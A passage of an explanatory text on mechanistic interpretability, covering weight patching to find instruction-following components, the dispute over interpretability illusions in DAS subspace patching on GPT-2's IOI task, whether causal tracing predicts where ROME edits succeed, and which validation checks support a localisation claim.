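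To measure that state, they subtract the trained model's average activation without an instruction from its average with one. This gives a reference direction at one layer and token. F is the similarity between a model's activation there and this direction, and the component's score is

(F(base model with copied weights) − F(base model)) / (F(trained model) − F(base model)).

Suppose F is 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the trained one. Copying a head's activation from the trained model raises F to 0.65, for a score of 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. Copying its weights raises F only to 0.23, for a score of 0.05. The head probably relays or combines signals, because its trained weights have little effect on F when its inputs come from the base model. An earlier neuron with a high weight score would be a better candidate for the source.

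Patching the weights of every neuron would take too many runs, so Sun and colleagues screen neurons by multiplying each weight's change by its gradient, the same kind of estimate used in attribution patching. They conclude that components in early layers supply the signal for following instructions, attention heads in middle layers gather and route it, and later components turn it into a response.

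The method locates what training changed, so it would miss a component that already worked the same way in the base model. It may also miss two components that work only when both have their new weights, because the basic test copies one at a time. For attention heads, it copies only the query and output matrices, so it can miss changes to keys and values. It also needs a suitable pair of models, so a researcher who has only GPT-2 Small can't use it to find which weights produce the signal for the order of the names.

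### Patches that open an unused route

A patch can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input x to its output y. It has three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and computes

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant because it is always 0, although changing it could change the output. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

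When we copy from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, patching h₃ changes the hidden values to (1, 0, 5) and the output to 5, as expected. But patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction includes only the disconnected value h₁ and the dormant value h₂. Because h₁ differs between the two runs, patching along this direction also changes h₂, which then affects the output.

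To see whether this happens in GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the MLP block of layer 8, which contributes little to the IOI task, and one in the residual stream after that layer. They split each direction into a part that can affect later computations and a part that can't, and patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders. The table shows the average percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference and, in brackets, the share of answers that flipped. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the other name on average.

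| Patched activation | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Readable part only | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Unreadable part only | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

Every direction in the residual stream is readable by at least one later component, so for that column Makelov and colleagues used the part that the three name movers' queries can't read.

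In the residual stream, the direction works about as well without its unreadable part, and patching the whole activation also works. In the MLP block, removing the unreadable part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. They found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so the effect does not depend on anything the block learned. They expect such directions in most MLP blocks between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

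Wu and colleagues reply that the test for an illusion can reject a faithful direction. In the toy network, h₃'s direction is (0, 0, 1), and its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the readable part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The test would therefore count h₃ as an illusion, even though h₃ carries the signal.

Their calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it makes it smaller. Their criticism of the toy example still holds, because the readable part of the diagonal direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of the effect, more than the faithful direction does. Neither version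 of the test can separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial there, because rotating the hidden values makes the diagonal direction the faithful one.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. They regard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and object that the logit difference can drop by a large percentage when the model's output has barely changed. For instance, if the right name's probability relative to the other name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. But GPT-2's average logit difference on IOI is about 3.5, so a 46.7% drop is roughly 1.6, which is a substantial change for one component.

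The remaining disagreement is over interpretation. The MLP block could contain two real signals for name order that cancel each other out, and a patch along one direction would separate them. Wu and colleagues see such results as facts about distributed representations, which a good method should uncover. Makelov and colleagues doubt that exact cancellation is common, especially since random weights produce the same effect. Their explanation seems more plausible for this block. Either way, a researcher looking for cross-sections should not select the block based on the DAS direction alone, because real activations from the reversed prompt do not shift the answer the right way.

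### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues chose the layer for their editing method, ROME, partly on the assumption that edits work best where causal tracing finds that a model holds a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly. For each fact, they compared the effect of causal tracing at a layer with how well ROME could insert a false answer by changing that layer's MLP weights.

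At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But this can't be the whole explanation. When Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer after noise had corrupted the subject, which is the situation causal tracing creates.

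Hase and colleagues argue that their result arises because tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model runs, while editing shows where a change would alter the model's answer. An edit at one layer might override what five or ten other layers contribute, so tracing can correctly locate the information without identifying the best layer to edit.

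The subspace experiments suggest how an edit can succeed in the wrong place. Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's weight changes in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL have nearly the same effect as changing activations along one direction. When they removed the unreadable part of that direction, the change produced less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The edit can therefore create a route through the block even if the block did not store the original fact.

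Successful steering at a site is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses the feature there. Steering may also work poorly at a true cross-section if later components add the old information again.

### Which checks support the conclusion together?

Suppose a search reports that the outputs of the S-inhibition heads carry the order of the names. The first check is to ablate these outputs by replacing them with their averages over both orders, keeping the sentence template the same. If the model uses the order carried by these outputs, the logit difference should fall. A small fall is not enough to reject the site, so the researcher should also ablate all four heads together and repeat the test with later heads held at their clean values.

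The next check is to patch the whole activation from a prompt in which only the order differs. This uses values that the model actually produces, and it should change the answer as predicted. The MLP block in layer 8 fails this check. If patching works only with a trained direction and not with the whole activation, the researcher needs independent evidence that the model uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues found such evidence for the direction in the residual stream. That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and the S-inhibition heads write to it.

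An attribute edit is more specific, because it changes the order and should leave the names unchanged. SAGE applies this test to a whole group of edges. In their work on SAEs, Makelov and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the edit as well as its success, since an edit that replaces nearly the whole activation is bound to work and is little evidence about individual features.

The prompts for these tests should differ from those used to find the site or train the direction. Makelov and colleagues used new names, objects, places and sentence templates to test their experiments on the order of the names, and found that DAS can overfit when the training prompts contain few names. Wu and colleagues criticise the factual-recall experiments in Makelov and colleagues' paper because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may do no more than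 produce the answer it was trained to produce.

Finally, the researcher should run the same procedure at control sites of similar size, where the feature should have no effect. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction at layer 7 on all 16 tokens before the last one, it changed only 3% of answers as predicted, compared with about 70% for the residual stream at the last token after layer 8. If the procedure also succeeds on a control, as it did on the MLP block with random weights, its success at the chosen site is not evidence that the model learned to use the feature at that site.
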